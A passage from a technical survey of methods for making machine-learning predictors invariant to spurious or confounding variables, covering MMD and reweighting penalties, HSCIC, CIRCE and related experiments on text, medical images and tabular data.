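A swap can also change something that the predictor ought to use. "Comfortable" is favourable, but it also describes the shoe. In the clothing task, "flattering" helps identify the product because people say it of dresses more often than of watches. If a random unfavourable adjective replaces it, the prediction may reasonably change. The replacement may also produce a phrase that nobody would write, and a model's predictions on such text are weak evidence of how it uses sentiment.

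*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) introduces about 2,500 pairs of prompts, each labelled by whether the demographic information affects what a correct response requires.

Results on a related problem suggest that the quality of automatic edits varies with the text. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) added automatically edited reviews to the training data and tested the classifiers on reviews that people had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 81.8% for one set of film reviews, but only from 51.4% to 66.2% for Kindle reviews.

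An important strength of the adjective test is that the penalised models were not trained on the edited reviews or the adjective lists, so they can't have learned to ignore those words in particular. Their lower sensitivity came from matching the distributions of predictions across ordinary reviews.

### Negation in sentence pairs

The last of the 2021 experiments used MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which "not" is associated with contradictions. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The data are anti-causal because annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label. Veitch and colleagues used Z to record whether the second sentence contained one of a small set of negation words. They measured accuracy for each of the six combinations of label and negation and reported the lowest.

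The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy while only slightly reducing overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve worst-group accuracy. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

This experiment does not test counterfactual invariance directly, because nobody rewrote the sentences with and without negation. An analyst also may not want full invariance here. Adding "not" to a sentence often changes whether it contradicts another, so a model that ignored negation entirely would make bad mistakes. Worst-group accuracy is the more sensible goal, and the penalty is useful for weakening an exaggerated association.

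In the MNLI experiments in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, ordinary BERT correctly classified 94.8% of contradictions with a negation word, but only 66.6% of neutral pairs with one. A different regulariser, also designed for invariance given the label, raised worst-group accuracy to 70.6%. GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, reached 70.3%.

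The worst group is hard to improve partly because it is small. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) count 1,521 pairs in the rarest combination of label and negation, out of 206,175 in the training set. A random batch of 1,024 would contain seven or eight such pairs, so the part of the conditional penalty that depends on this group would be very noisy. In their experiments without group labels, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.4% on MNLI, and none of the methods they tabulated exceeded 66.8%.

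### Later comparisons

Benchmarks often include a method called MMD, but it may not be the penalty described here. In the comparison by Kaur and colleagues, the standard version matched predictions across domains, such as different sources of images, not across values of a named confounder. On coloured digits, it scored 29.7% accuracy on the test domain, compared with 30.9% for ordinary training. A version that also conditioned on the label scored 29.4%. Kaur and colleagues' own MMD penalty, which targeted colour and conditioned on label and domain, scored 70.4%, and label errors limited the best possible score to 75%. A poor benchmark result for the standard version is therefore weak evidence against a penalty that targets the right variable.

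Recent comparisons on text, such as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) and *UNMASK* (2026), mostly use methods that balance or reweight groups. The closest follow-up to the 2021 experiments is *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, by Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026). They adopt the distinctions between causal and anti-causal tasks and between confounding and selection, but test invariant risk minimisation rather than an MMD penalty.

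They kept a small version of BERT fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top of it. They trained the classifier in two environments where a shortcut predicted the label to different degrees, and tested it on data where the shortcut's association with the label was reversed. The table gives accuracy for two of their tasks, predicting the helpfulness of Amazon book reviews and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions.

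| Task and source of the association | Ordinary, as in training | Invariant, as in training | Ordinary, reversed | Invariant, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, confounding | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Helpfulness, selection | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| Film genre, confounding | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Film genre, selection | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

Across nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, the invariant models lost between 2.2 and 11.7 percentage points under training conditions and gained between 6.9 and 58.1 when the association reversed. Veitch and colleagues found the same trade-off with a different method. The results provide little evidence about matching a penalty to the graph, because Grunenwald and colleagues used the same penalty throughout. They conclude that the penalty's success depended less on the source of the association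 than on whether the association varied between environments.

In another test, they inserted actors' names into film reviews, mostly "Morgan Freeman" into positive reviews and "Adam Sandler" into negative ones. The ordinary classifier was right on 87.0% of test reviews when the name matched the sentiment and on 57.4% when it did not. With a strong invariance penalty, these figures were 72.6% and 67.1%, but accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. An actor's name is a harder shortcut to remove than a meaningless suffix because the language model already has associations with the name from its original training.

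## Reweighting to remove the confounding, 2021 to 2022

For anti-causal data, the conditional penalty enforces the right independence, but it compares cases only within groups that share a label, and some of these groups are very small. The marginal penalty compares larger groups, but it penalizes good predictors whenever Y and Z are associated. Makar and colleagues weight the training data to remove this association, which makes the marginal penalty the right one for the weighted data.

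### The weights

A case with label y and confounder value z gets the weight

$$u(y,z)=\frac{P(Y=y)\,P(Z=z)}{P(Y=y,Z=z)}.$$

The numerator is how common the combination would be if Y and Z were independent, and the denominator is how common it really is. Suppose Y and Z are binary and balanced, and agree in 90% of 1,000 cases:

| | Cases | Weight of each case | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y and Z agree | 900 | 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.56 | 500 |
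| Y and Z disagree | 100 | 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 | 500 |

After weighting, agreement and disagreement are equally common, as in the unconfounded distribution P°. The weighted risk is also the risk in P°. If R_zy is the average loss among cases with Z = z and Y = y, then

$$\mathbb E_P[u(Y,Z)\,\ell(f(X),Y)]=\sum_{y,z}P(y,z)\,u(y,z)\,R_{zy}=\sum_{y,z}P(y)P(z)\,R_{zy}=R_{P^\circ}(f).$$

The last step holds in anti-causal data because R_zy is the same in every distribution of the family.

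Weighting reduces precision because 100 cases now have half of the total weight. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, (Σu)²/Σu², which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise average. Here it is 360, or 36% of the data. For balanced variables that agree with probability ρ, the effective sample size as a share of the data is 4ρ(1 − ρ). At 99% agreement, this share is 4%, and each rare case has a weight of 50.

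### Why the weights and the penalty need each other

Makar and colleagues split the network into two parts, f(x) = h(φ(x)). The first part, φ, turns the input into a list of numbers called a *representation*, and h predicts the label from it. They apply the penalty to the representation and minimise

$$\sum_i \tilde u_i\,\ell\big(h(\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2\big(P^u_{\phi\mid Z=0},\,P^u_{\phi\mid Z=1}\big),$$

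where the ũ are the weights, scaled to add up to one. The superscript u means that the MMD estimate is weighted too: the similarity of each pair of cases counts in proportion to the product of their weights. If the representation is independent of Z in P°, so is any prediction computed from it.

Without the weights, the penalty would discourage the predictor from using the stable feature. In the 90/80 example, it did so because the rates of positive predictions differed between the two values of Z. In the weighted data, both rates are 50%, and the penalty on this feature disappears. Makar and colleagues prove for linear models that a strict enough penalty rules out the best risk-invariant predictor when the data are unweighted and the label is associated with Z.

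Weights alone would be enough with unlimited data, because the best predictor in P° does not use Z. But with 1,000 cases, an accidental pattern among the 100 rare ones can strongly influence training. The penalty counters this by pushing the representation toward the same distribution for both values of Z, which the model would otherwise have to learn from those few cases.

Makar and colleagues say their results extend beyond anti-causal data as long as the association is purely spurious. This claim is too broad for confounded causal-direction data. In the example of substance and books, balancing tone and helpfulness created an association between tone and substance, so a penalty on the weighted data would count against a predictor of substance.

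### When a combination is missing

The method assumes *overlap*, meaning that every label in the training data occurs with every value of Z in the data. The overlap condition in the minimax theorem was different and only required each value of Z to occur with at least two labels.

If Y and Z always agree, every case has a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the weighting changes nothing. The marginal penalty then discourages the predictor from distinguishing the two labels, which is its task. The conditional penalty has no effect because it compares cases with the same label but different values of Z, and there are none. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) calls this case "perfect spurious correlation".

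A predictor that used only the unaffected part of the input would still work, but the data can't distinguish it from one that used Z. Makar and D'Amour therefore say that a model's behaviour on missing combinations can't be learned from the observed data. An analyst who finds a missing combination needs more data or a further assumption, since increasing λ won't solve the problem.

### From a small penalty to a small loss of accuracy

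Suppose the MMD between the two groups' representations in P° is at most τ. Makar and colleagues prove that the risk in any target distribution of their family is then at most

$$R_{P_t}(f)\le R_{P^\circ}(f)+2\tau,$$

provided the label is a function of the representation. The proof has three steps.

1. A target differs from P° only in how often each value of Z occurs with each label. The difference in risk is therefore
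$$R_{P_t}(f)-R_{P^\circ}(f)=\sum_y P(y)\,\beta_y\,(R_{0y}-R_{1y}),$$
where β_y = P_t(Z = 0 | Y = y) − P°(Z = 0) lies between −1 and 1.
2. The proof assumes that the class of functions over which MMD takes its maximum includes the loss multiplied by the label. The product is zero when Y = 0, so its averages in the two groups differ by P(Y = 1)(R₀₁ − R₁₁), and this difference can't exceed τ. A similar argument covers Y = 0.
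3. Each of the two terms in the sum is then at most τ in size.

The condition on the label is strong, and it fails in the 90/80 example, where the best available feature matches the label only 80% of the time. The bound also applies to the population MMD, which can be larger than the MMD a network reaches on its training data. The bound is more useful for explaining why the penalty helps than for calculating a number for a particular model.

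Makar and colleagues also argue that the penalty reduces the data needed. They show this for logistic regression, where the prediction depends on a weighted sum w·x and the length of w is at most A. Let Δ be the difference between the average inputs of the two Z groups in P°. For photographs of birds, Δ would run from the typical land background to the typical water background. Keeping the MMD below τ forces |w·Δ| ≤ τ, so the model can make little use of the direction Δ.

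The saving shows up in *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class of predictors can fit random labels. A class that fits them less well needs fewer cases before its training risk is close to its true risk. The upper bounds on this complexity with n cases are

$$\text{without the penalty: }\frac{A\sqrt{B_\Delta^2+B_{\text{rest}}^2}}{\sqrt n},\qquad \text{with it: }\frac{A\,B_{\text{rest}}+\tau B_\Delta/\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sqrt n},$$

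where B_Δ is the largest extent of any input along Δ and B_rest is the largest extent in the remaining directions. If B_Δ = 3, B_rest = 1 and τ = 0, the bounds are 3.16A/√n and A/√n, so the penalised model has the same bound with a tenth of the data. In P° this restriction costs nothing, because the best risk-invariant predictor satisfies it.

This compares upper bounds, not actual error rates, and a neural network does not confine the background to one direction. When the label and background are associated in the training data, the full bound also grows with the largest weight, so a strong association can cancel the improvement.

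### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Choosing settings such as λ by accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution favours models that use Z. The penalty can also overfit, so that the two groups' representations match on the training cases but not on new ones.

To choose a model, Makar and colleagues therefore divide the validation data into five parts, estimate the weighted MMD on each, and use a t-test to check whether the mean differs from zero. They reject every model with a p-value below 0.05 and choose the best-performing of the rest. In their experiments, they tried penalty strengths of 10³, 10⁵ and 10⁷ and kernel bandwidths of 10, 100 and 1,000.

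The test is a rough filter. A model with a large MMD can pass because five noisy estimates are too few to detect it. The test can also reject a model that satisfies the independence, because the researchers used the MMD estimate that includes self-pairs, which is biased upward.

### Water birds and chest X-rays

In their first experiment, Makar and colleagues pasted photographs of gulls and warblers onto water and land backgrounds. Y was the type of bird and Z was the background. They randomly flipped 1% of the labels and fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, in 20 simulations with different data splits and combinations of birds and backgrounds.

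When bird and background agreed in 90% of the training images, the weighted penalty did best overall, especially on test sets that differed most from the training data, though its performance still depended somewhat on the background. Weighting with an ordinary L2 penalty on the network's parameters was the best method without MMD. Removing parts of the method one at a time showed that training with the weighted penalty gave the largest gain and the two-step selection gave a further gain. A strict, unweighted marginal penalty produced a fairly robust model that performed poorly.

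They also trained models on data in which bird and background were unassociated. All the weights are then roughly equal, so any benefit must come from the penalty itself. The penalised models still did better, even on test data like the training data, as expected from the argument about sample size. But these experiments used 200 land and 300 water backgrounds that the researchers had hand-picked, because many of the originals were hard to tell apart. With the original backgrounds, no method was clearly better than the others when bird and background were unassociated.

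The second experiment used chest X-rays to detect pneumonia, with sex as Z. In the training data, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The network was DenseNet-121, and there were five simulations. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that the model scores a random pneumonia patient above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Standard errors are in brackets.

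| Training method | No association at test | Same association as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and marginal MMD | 0.75 (0.006) | 0.85 (0.007) |
| Conditional MMD | 0.71 (0.024) | 0.73 (0.050) |
| Marginal MMD without weights | 0.70 (0.013) | 0.75 (0.033) |
| Weights alone | 0.69 (0.019) | 0.86 (0.010) |
| Standard training | 0.62 (0.066) | 0.71 (0.063) |

The clearest result is that adding the penalty to the weights raised the AUROC under shift by 0.06, about three standard errors, with almost no loss of performance on data like the training data. The combination's lead of 0.04 over the conditional penalty is less certain, at about 1.6 standard errors.

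Standard training did surprisingly badly in the last column, where using sex should have helped it. Using sex did help in Makar and D'Amour's study of the same task, which trained for 50 passes through the data instead of 10. The 0.71 probably reflects unstable training in some of the five runs. The gain of 0.13 under shift may therefore be due partly to a badly trained baseline.

### Whether small batches explain the conditional penalty's results

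Makar and colleagues conjecture that the conditional penalty does worse than the weighted one because it must split every batch by label. With 16 images per batch and a label that occurs in 10% of cases, one of its two comparisons would use about two images. In Makar and D'Amour's study, about one batch in seven would contain no men with pneumonia, leaving nobody to compare with the women who had it.

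The weighted penalty relies on the same rare cases, but less heavily. If Y is balanced, the weighted gap between the two groups' average representations is the mean of the gap among cases with Y = 1 and the gap among cases with Y = 0. Averaging two equally noisy estimates halves the variance, although chance differences in the number of rare cases per batch add some noise back. However, gaps in opposite directions can cancel, so independence from Z in P° does not by itself imply independence given the label. The method therefore also relies on the prediction loss to make the representation informative about Y.

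Several results support the conjecture:

- On the bird images, the weighted penalty was far more accurate than the conditional one at a batch size of 16. The conditional penalty's AUROC varied more at every batch size tested.
- On the X-rays, Makar and D'Amour found that the MMD measured in training was a poorer guide to the MMD on test data when they used the conditional penalty. Both came from the same distribution, so the discrepancy was an estimation error.
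- Goldstein, Puli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Invariant Representations with Missing Data*, identified the same source of variance and used batches of 1,500 and 4,000. On handwritten digits with a textured background as Z, a conditional penalty raised test accuracy from 13% to 74%, when label errors limited it to about 75%.

Veitch and colleagues also had good results with a conditional penalty and batches of 1,024 reviews, so the conditional penalty seems to work when batches are large enough. But batch size may not be the whole explanation, because the conditional penalty was also unusually sensitive to unclear backgrounds in the bird images. A direct test would repeat the X-ray experiment with much larger batches.

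Weighting can also be unstable when some combinations are very rare, because their weights become very large. Makar and D'Amour suggest comparing the conditional MMD on training and validation data. If the two values are close, the conditional penalty is usable. If they are far apart, the weighted penalty is probably better.

### Several named confounders

Overlap quickly becomes harder to satisfy as the number of named confounders grows. A binary label forms 8 combinations with two binary confounders and 8,192 with 12. In *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, Zheng and Makar (2022) therefore try to identify which recorded variables matter before weighting. In their anti-causal graph, a variable matters only if it directly affects the input.

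The method drops a variable if it is independent of the label given the other recorded variables, or independent of the image given the label and the other variables. Such tests are unreliable on raw pixels, so the method first trains a model to predict the recorded variables from the image, then runs the tests on those predictions. In one experiment on bird images, only the background and some artificial camera marks affected the image, while ten other variables affected only the label. The method correctly identified the background and camera marks in all ten simulations, while testing the raw images identified both in only one.

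Zheng and Makar use a classifier to compute weights for variables of any type. They shuffle the labels, which breaks their association with Z, and train the classifier to tell shuffled pairs of Y and Z from real ones. The weight of a pair is the odds that it was shuffled. They replace MMD with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of dependence that also handles continuous variables. They also replace the t-test with a permutation test, which compares the measured dependence with its values after shuffling Z. This avoids testing against zero a quantity that is never negative.

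On the bird data, the paper's method did best when the associations reversed. The evidence is weaker on photographs of the retina, where Z was an artificial mark and the label was the severity of diabetic eye disease. The AUROC after reversal was 0.72 with weights and penalty, 0.68 with weights alone and 0.69 with standard training. The lead over standard training is only about one standard error, although the paper describes the result as a vast improvement.

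More recent medical studies disagree about how much a penalty adds to rebalancing. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) trained models on data with two confounders, each associated with the label in 90% of cases. They penalized mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero when variables are independent. They compared this penalty with resampling the rare combinations, which has much the same purpose as weighting.

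| Task and confounders | Test data | Rebalancing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs; sex and age | Reversed association | 70.3% | 70.4% |
| Fluid around the lungs; sex and age | No association | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| Age group from brain scans; sex and dataset | Reversed association | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| Age group from brain scans; sex and dataset | No association | 87.3% | 82.6% |

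The penalty and rebalancing performed almost equally well on X-rays, and rebalancing did better on brain scans without the association. Fay and colleagues prefer the penalty partly because rebalancing more than tripled the brain-scan training set. Weighting the examples would avoid this increase because it adds no copies.

The study did not combine the two approaches, but *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) did. Across digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans, its best models used both rebalancing and a method that separates information about Y and Z in the representation. These models were more robust than those trained with rebalancing alone and took about as long to train. This supports the central idea of Makar and colleagues but not their specific penalty. The benchmark's MMD compares the distributions of two parts of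 the representation, one used for Y and the other for Z. It would be zero if the two parts were identical, so it does not measure dependence between them.

### Missing and wrong values of Z

Medical records often lack Z, the variable that a model should ignore. Goldstein and colleagues show that estimating the penalty only from cases with a recorded Z can fail, because a predictor can satisfy the independence condition among those cases but violate it in the whole population, or vice versa.

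Three corrections address missing values of Z. The first gives more weight to cases with a recorded Z that resemble those without one. The second predicts Z from the input and the label and uses the predicted probabilities in the penalty. The third combines the two and is *doubly robust*, meaning that with enough data it is correct if either the weights or the predicted probabilities are correct. All three assume that, given the input and the label, whether Z is recorded does not depend on its value.

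The table gives test accuracy after the association between Y and Z reversed. The hospital task was to predict whether a stay in intensive care would last more than 2.5 days, and Z was whether the record listed the patient as white.

| Values of Z used in the penalty | Textured digits | Hospital stay |
|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 13% | 64% |
| Recorded values only | 63% | 64% |
| Predicted probabilities | 73% | 66% |
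| Doubly robust combination | 72% | 62% |
| All true values | 74% | 66% |

Predicted probabilities did almost as well as complete data in both tasks. The doubly robust estimate did worse than training without a penalty on the hospital data because it was too variable. Goldstein and colleagues recommend trying all three corrections and choosing among them based on validation results.

Wrong values of Z are a more serious problem for weighting, because they make up a large share of the rare cells. Suppose Y and Z agree in 90% of cases, and 10% of the recorded values of Z are wrong at random. Then Y and the recorded Z disagree in 18% of cases, made up of 9% where Y and the true Z disagree and 9% where Z was recorded wrongly. Half of the cases with large weights therefore have them because of a recording error. After weighting, Y and the recorded Z are independent, but Y and the true Z still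 agree in 74% of cases instead of the intended 50%.

Errors in Y fill the rare cells in the same way, and the examples with the most weight then have the wrong labels. Label errors can also badly damage related methods. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), the worst-group accuracy of GroupDRO on images of water birds fell from 90.6% to 52.2% when 30% of the class labels were wrong. GroupDRO concentrates on groups with high loss, and wrong labels produce high losses.

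*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a way to limit the damage using group labels only for a small, carefully checked set, which guides the weights of the remaining data. The method gave almost all the mislabelled minority cases weights close to zero, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the class labels outside the checked set were wrong. The paper advises analysts with a limited budget to spend more of it on the quality of the small set. Weights based only on cell frequencies, like those of Makar and colleagues, can't make this correction because they give every case in a cell the same weight, whether or not its label is right.

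## Kernel penalties for continuous confounders and labels, 2022 onwards

The conditional MMD penalty compares cases that share a label but differ in Z. Suppose a predictor should infer a product's price (Y) from a review while ignoring the review's sentiment (Z), scored from −1 to 1. The product comes before the review, so the data are anti-causal and predictions should be independent of sentiment given price. But if prices are exact to the cent, a batch will rarely contain two reviews with the same price, so the penalty will have few cases to compare.

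HSIC, the kernel measure that Zheng and Makar used, can handle a continuous confounder Z, but a continuous label Y is harder. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the data contain only one observation for each value of a continuous conditioning variable such as Y. Any method must therefore assume that cases with similar values of Y behave similarly.

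An analyst could sort prices into bands and treat each band as one label. But within a band from $20 to $40, more expensive products may still get more positive reviews. A perfect predictor of price would then be associated with sentiment inside the band, which would increase its penalty. If prices are spread evenly and sentiment rises linearly with price, this false covariance is proportional to the square of the band's width. Narrower bands therefore reduce it quickly, but 50 bands leave only about 20 reviews each in a batch of 1,024.

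*Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) gives a general bound on this kind of error. Replacing the conditioning variable with a coarser summary creates no false dependence if the summary keeps everything that helps predict one of the other two variables, or if what it loses about one is uncorrelated with what it loses about the other. In the example, price bands fail both conditions because the exact price helps predict both the output and the sentiment.

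### Conditional mean embeddings

Kernel methods avoid bands by borrowing information from cases with similar labels. MMD already describes a distribution by an average: put a small bump, the kernel function k(·, a), on each observation a, and average the bumps. This average is the distribution's *mean embedding*, and MMD is the distance between two of them. A *conditional mean embedding* is the same average for cases with a given label:

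$$\mu_{f\mid Y=y}=\mathbb E\big[k(\cdot,f(X))\mid Y=y\big].$$

*Kernel ridge regression* estimates it as a weighted sum over all n cases:

$$\hat\mu_{f\mid Y=y}=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(y)\,k(\cdot,f(x_i)),\qquad w(y)=(K_Y+n\lambda I)^{-1}k_Y(y).$$

The matrix K_Y holds the similarity between every pair of labels in the data, and k_Y(y) holds the similarity between y and each label. If two cases have labels 1 and 2, the kernel is Gaussian with σ = 1, and nλ = 0.1, then the weights at y = 1 are 0.87 for the first case and 0.07 for the second. At y = 1.5, both weights are 0.52.

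Here λ is the ridge parameter, not the weight on a penalty. The estimate follows the noise in individual cases if λ is too small and is too smooth if λ is too large. *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (2026) bounds the error by a multiple of λ⁻¹n^(−1/2) + λ^(1/2), whose terms represent these two problems respectively. Choosing λ to balance them makes the bound shrink like n^(−1/6), so halving the bound takes 64 times as much data. Smoother relationships are easier to learn, but conditional mean embeddings still need far more data than ordinary averages.

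### HSCIC and its weight

Quinzan and colleagues build a penalty from these embeddings, the *Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion* (HSCIC). It measures how far predictions are from being independent of Z, together with other observed variables W, given a set of variables S. They include W because, under assumptions they state, this stronger independence implies distributional counterfactual invariance. For each value s, the measure is

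$$H(s)=\big\lVert \mu_{f,(Z,W)\mid S=s}-\mu_{f\mid S=s}\otimes\mu_{(Z,W)\mid S=s}\big\rVert.$$

The first term is the joint embedding of f and (Z, W), and the second is what that embedding would be if f and (Z, W) were independent given S = s. With a Gaussian kernel, H(s) is zero for almost every s exactly when this conditional independence holds.

If all three regressions use the same kernel on S and the same λ, they share the weights w = w(s). Expanding the square then gives the estimate

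$$\hat H^2(s)=w^\top(K_f\odot K_{ZW})w-2\,w^\top\big[(K_fw)\odot(K_{ZW}w)\big]+(w^\top K_fw)(w^\top K_{ZW}w),$$

where ⊙ multiplies matrices or vectors entry by entry. If every weight were 1/n, this would be a standard estimate of HSIC. HSCIC is therefore a local version of HSIC that concentrates on cases whose S is close to s. Averaging over the cases in a batch gives a single penalty, and training minimises

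$$L(f)+\gamma\cdot\mathrm{HSCIC}(f,(Z,W)\mid S),$$

where L is the prediction loss.

Including W makes the requirement very strict. If the network's only inputs are Z, W and S, and its output is independent of Z and W given S, then the output must be a function of S alone. A very large γ therefore gives much the same predictor as training on only the variables in S. The advantage of the penalty is that γ can also take intermediate values.

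Quinzan and colleagues argue that data alone cannot determine γ, since it expresses how much accuracy the analyst is willing to give up. They suggest a three-step rule:

1. Train a predictor without the penalty and record its performance.
2. Set a tolerance, such as a 5% drop in accuracy or a 10% rise in squared error.
3. Search between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁴, on a logarithmic scale, for the largest γ that stays within the tolerance.

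This rule is easy to apply because it needs no counterfactuals, but it measures accuracy on data like the training data. In the earlier 90/80 example, a tolerance of five points would rule out the invariant predictor. In the researchers' illustration, lowering the required accuracy from 90% to 70% and then to 1% hardly changed their measure of invariance, from 0.031 to 0.030 and then 0.029, with standard deviations of 0.008–0.009.

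### Measuring invariance in a simulator

That measure is the *variance of counterfactuals* (VCF):

$$\mathrm{VCF}(f)=\mathbb E_{w}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{z'\sim P_Z}\big(\mathbb E[\hat Y(z')\mid W=w]\big)\Big],$$

where Ŷ(z′) is the prediction with Z set to z′, and W now stands for all the variables that describe the observed case. To estimate VCF, a program takes a case, sets Z to many different values, calculates the prediction for each and finds the variance. It then averages over cases. If a predictor gives a review a score of 0.8 in a favourable tone and 0.4 in an unfavourable one, and both tones are equally common, the variance for that review is 0.04. A predictor that reverses a yes-or-no verdict whenever the tone changes has a VCF of 0.25, even if it says yes equally often in both tones.

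For a deterministic predictor, VCF is zero exactly when the predictor is distributionally invariant given W. Calculating VCF requires the true causal model, so it is available only for fully or partly simulated data.

Quinzan and colleagues compared HSCIC with two methods from Kusner and colleagues, one that predicts from variables that Z does not affect and one that predicts from residuals. The table gives averages over nine runs for two simulated datasets.

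| Method | Dataset 1, squared error | Dataset 1, VCF | Dataset 2, squared error | Dataset 2, VCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSCIC, γ = 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.055 | 0.0000006 | 0.056 |
| HSCIC, γ = 0.5 | 0.0007 | 0.052 | 0.0016 | 0.011 |
| HSCIC, γ = 1 | 0.0035 | 0.049 | 0.0028 | 0.0014 |
| Unaffected variables only | 0.0103 | 0 | 0.0046 | 0 |
| Residuals | 0.0027 | 0.060 | 0.0040 | 0.026 |

The penalty worked well on the second dataset. With γ = 1, VCF was one-fortieth of its value with almost no penalty, and both the error and VCF were lower than with residuals. On the first dataset, the same increase in γ reduced VCF by only 11%, while the error rose almost 300-fold. The label there is little more than the sum of Z and a variable that Z affects, so the penalty conflicts strongly with the prediction loss. The comparison with residuals favours HSCIC, because both simulators violate the additive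 assumption that residuals rely on.

On a third simulated dataset, they tried adding artificial cases with new values of Z to the training data. When they also adjusted the variable that Z affects, VCF was 0.0030 and squared error was 0.0001. HSCIC with γ = 1 had a lower VCF, 0.0004, but a higher error, 0.0025. An analyst who can accept some dependence on Z might therefore prefer the artificial cases.

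They also compared their method with that of Veitch and colleagues on data with the two graphs from the 2021 paper, replacing MMD with kernel measures for continuous variables. In causal-direction data, both methods had a VCF of 0.19 with γ = 0.5 and 0.18 with γ = 1. In anti-causal data, the values were between 1.5 and 1.9, and most of the differences were within the variation between runs. Neither method came close to invariance at these settings.

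### Images and incomes

The dSprites dataset contains black-and-white images of shapes that vary in position, size and orientation. Quinzan and colleagues used the horizontal position as Z and created a numerical label that depends on it. As γ rose to 500, VCF fell almost to zero. Squared error unavoidably rose, because Z directly affects the label.

The researchers tested the penalty on real data from the UCI Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person's income is above a threshold. Z consisted of gender and age. The penalty also covered marital status, education, occupation, work class and hours of work, and conditioned on race and nationality. The true counterfactuals are unknown, so the researchers calculated VCF with a causal model estimated from the data. The VCF results are therefore reliable only if that model is accurate.

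Accuracy fell at first as γ increased, then levelled off. When VCF was close to zero, the predictor was about as accurate as one that used only variables unaffected by gender and age. This follows from the penalty's definition, because complete independence leaves the predictor only race and nationality to use. Such a predictor would be invariant to gender and age in the paper's model, but few analysts would call it a fair way to predict incomes.

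### CIRCE: one regression before training

HSCIC is expensive because f changes at every training step, so the program must repeatedly estimate the conditional embeddings that involve its output. Each estimate uses only the current batch. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, avoid this with a result that J. J. Daudin published in 1980. It states that f(X) is independent of Z given Y if and only if

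$$\mathbb E\Big[g(f(X))\big(h(Z,Y)-\mathbb E[h(Z,Y)\mid Y]\big)\Big]=0$$

for all functions g and h with finite variance. The inner bracket is a residual, the part of h(Z, Y) that Y does not predict. Conditional independence means that no function of the prediction is correlated with any such residual.

Only the Z term needs a residual. Subtracting E[g(f(X)) | Y] from g(f(X)) would not change the expectation, because the subtracted term depends only on Y and the Z residual has mean zero for every value of Y. The regression therefore does not involve the predictor and can be completed before training starts.

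Pogodin and colleagues turn the condition into a penalty called the *conditional independence regression covariance* (CIRCE). It works as follows.

1. Set aside M pairs of Y and Z. The corresponding inputs X are not needed.
2. Use kernel ridge regression to estimate μ_{Z|Y}, the conditional mean of the kernel features ψ(Z). Choose λ and the width of the kernel on Y by leave-one-out validation, which predicts each pair from all the others.
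3. In each training batch of B cases, calculate the residual ψ(zᵢ) − μ̂_{Z|Y}(yᵢ) for every case, and put the inner products of these residuals in a matrix K_Z^c.
4. Add the following penalty to the prediction loss:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CIRCE}}=\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i,j}(K_f)_{ij}\,(K_Y)_{ij}\,(K_Z^c)_{ij}.$$

For each pair of cases, a term in the penalty multiplies the similarity of their predictions, the similarity of their labels and the inner product of their residuals. The penalty is large when cases with similar labels and similar residuals also get similar predictions. With rich enough kernels, such as the Gaussian, the penalty's population value is zero exactly when the conditional independence holds.

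In the most favourable case they consider, the estimation error is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt B}+\frac{1}{M^{1/4}}.$$

Halving the first term requires a batch four times as large, while halving the second requires 16 times as many pairs of Y and Z. The exponent on M is smaller for less smooth relationships and can approach zero.

### Comparison with the generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proposed a simpler measure. The *generalised covariance measure* (GCM) predicts both f(X) and Z from Y, multiplies the two residuals for each case and compares the average product with its variation:

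$$R_i=\big(f(x_i)-\hat f(y_i)\big)\big(z_i-\hat z(y_i)\big),\qquad T=\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar R}{\operatorname{sd}(R)}.$$

If f(X) or Z has several dimensions, GCM uses the largest absolute value of T over all pairs of dimensions.

| Penalty | Conditional means to estimate given Y | Needed again in each batch |
|---|---|---|
| HSCIC | f(X) and Z jointly, f(X), Z | The first two |
| GCM | f(X), Z | f(X) |
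| CIRCE | Z | None |

GCM predicts ordinary numbers rather than whole embeddings, which is easier with a small batch. But it detects only covariance between the residuals, so it misses some forms of dependence.

### Tests of CIRCE

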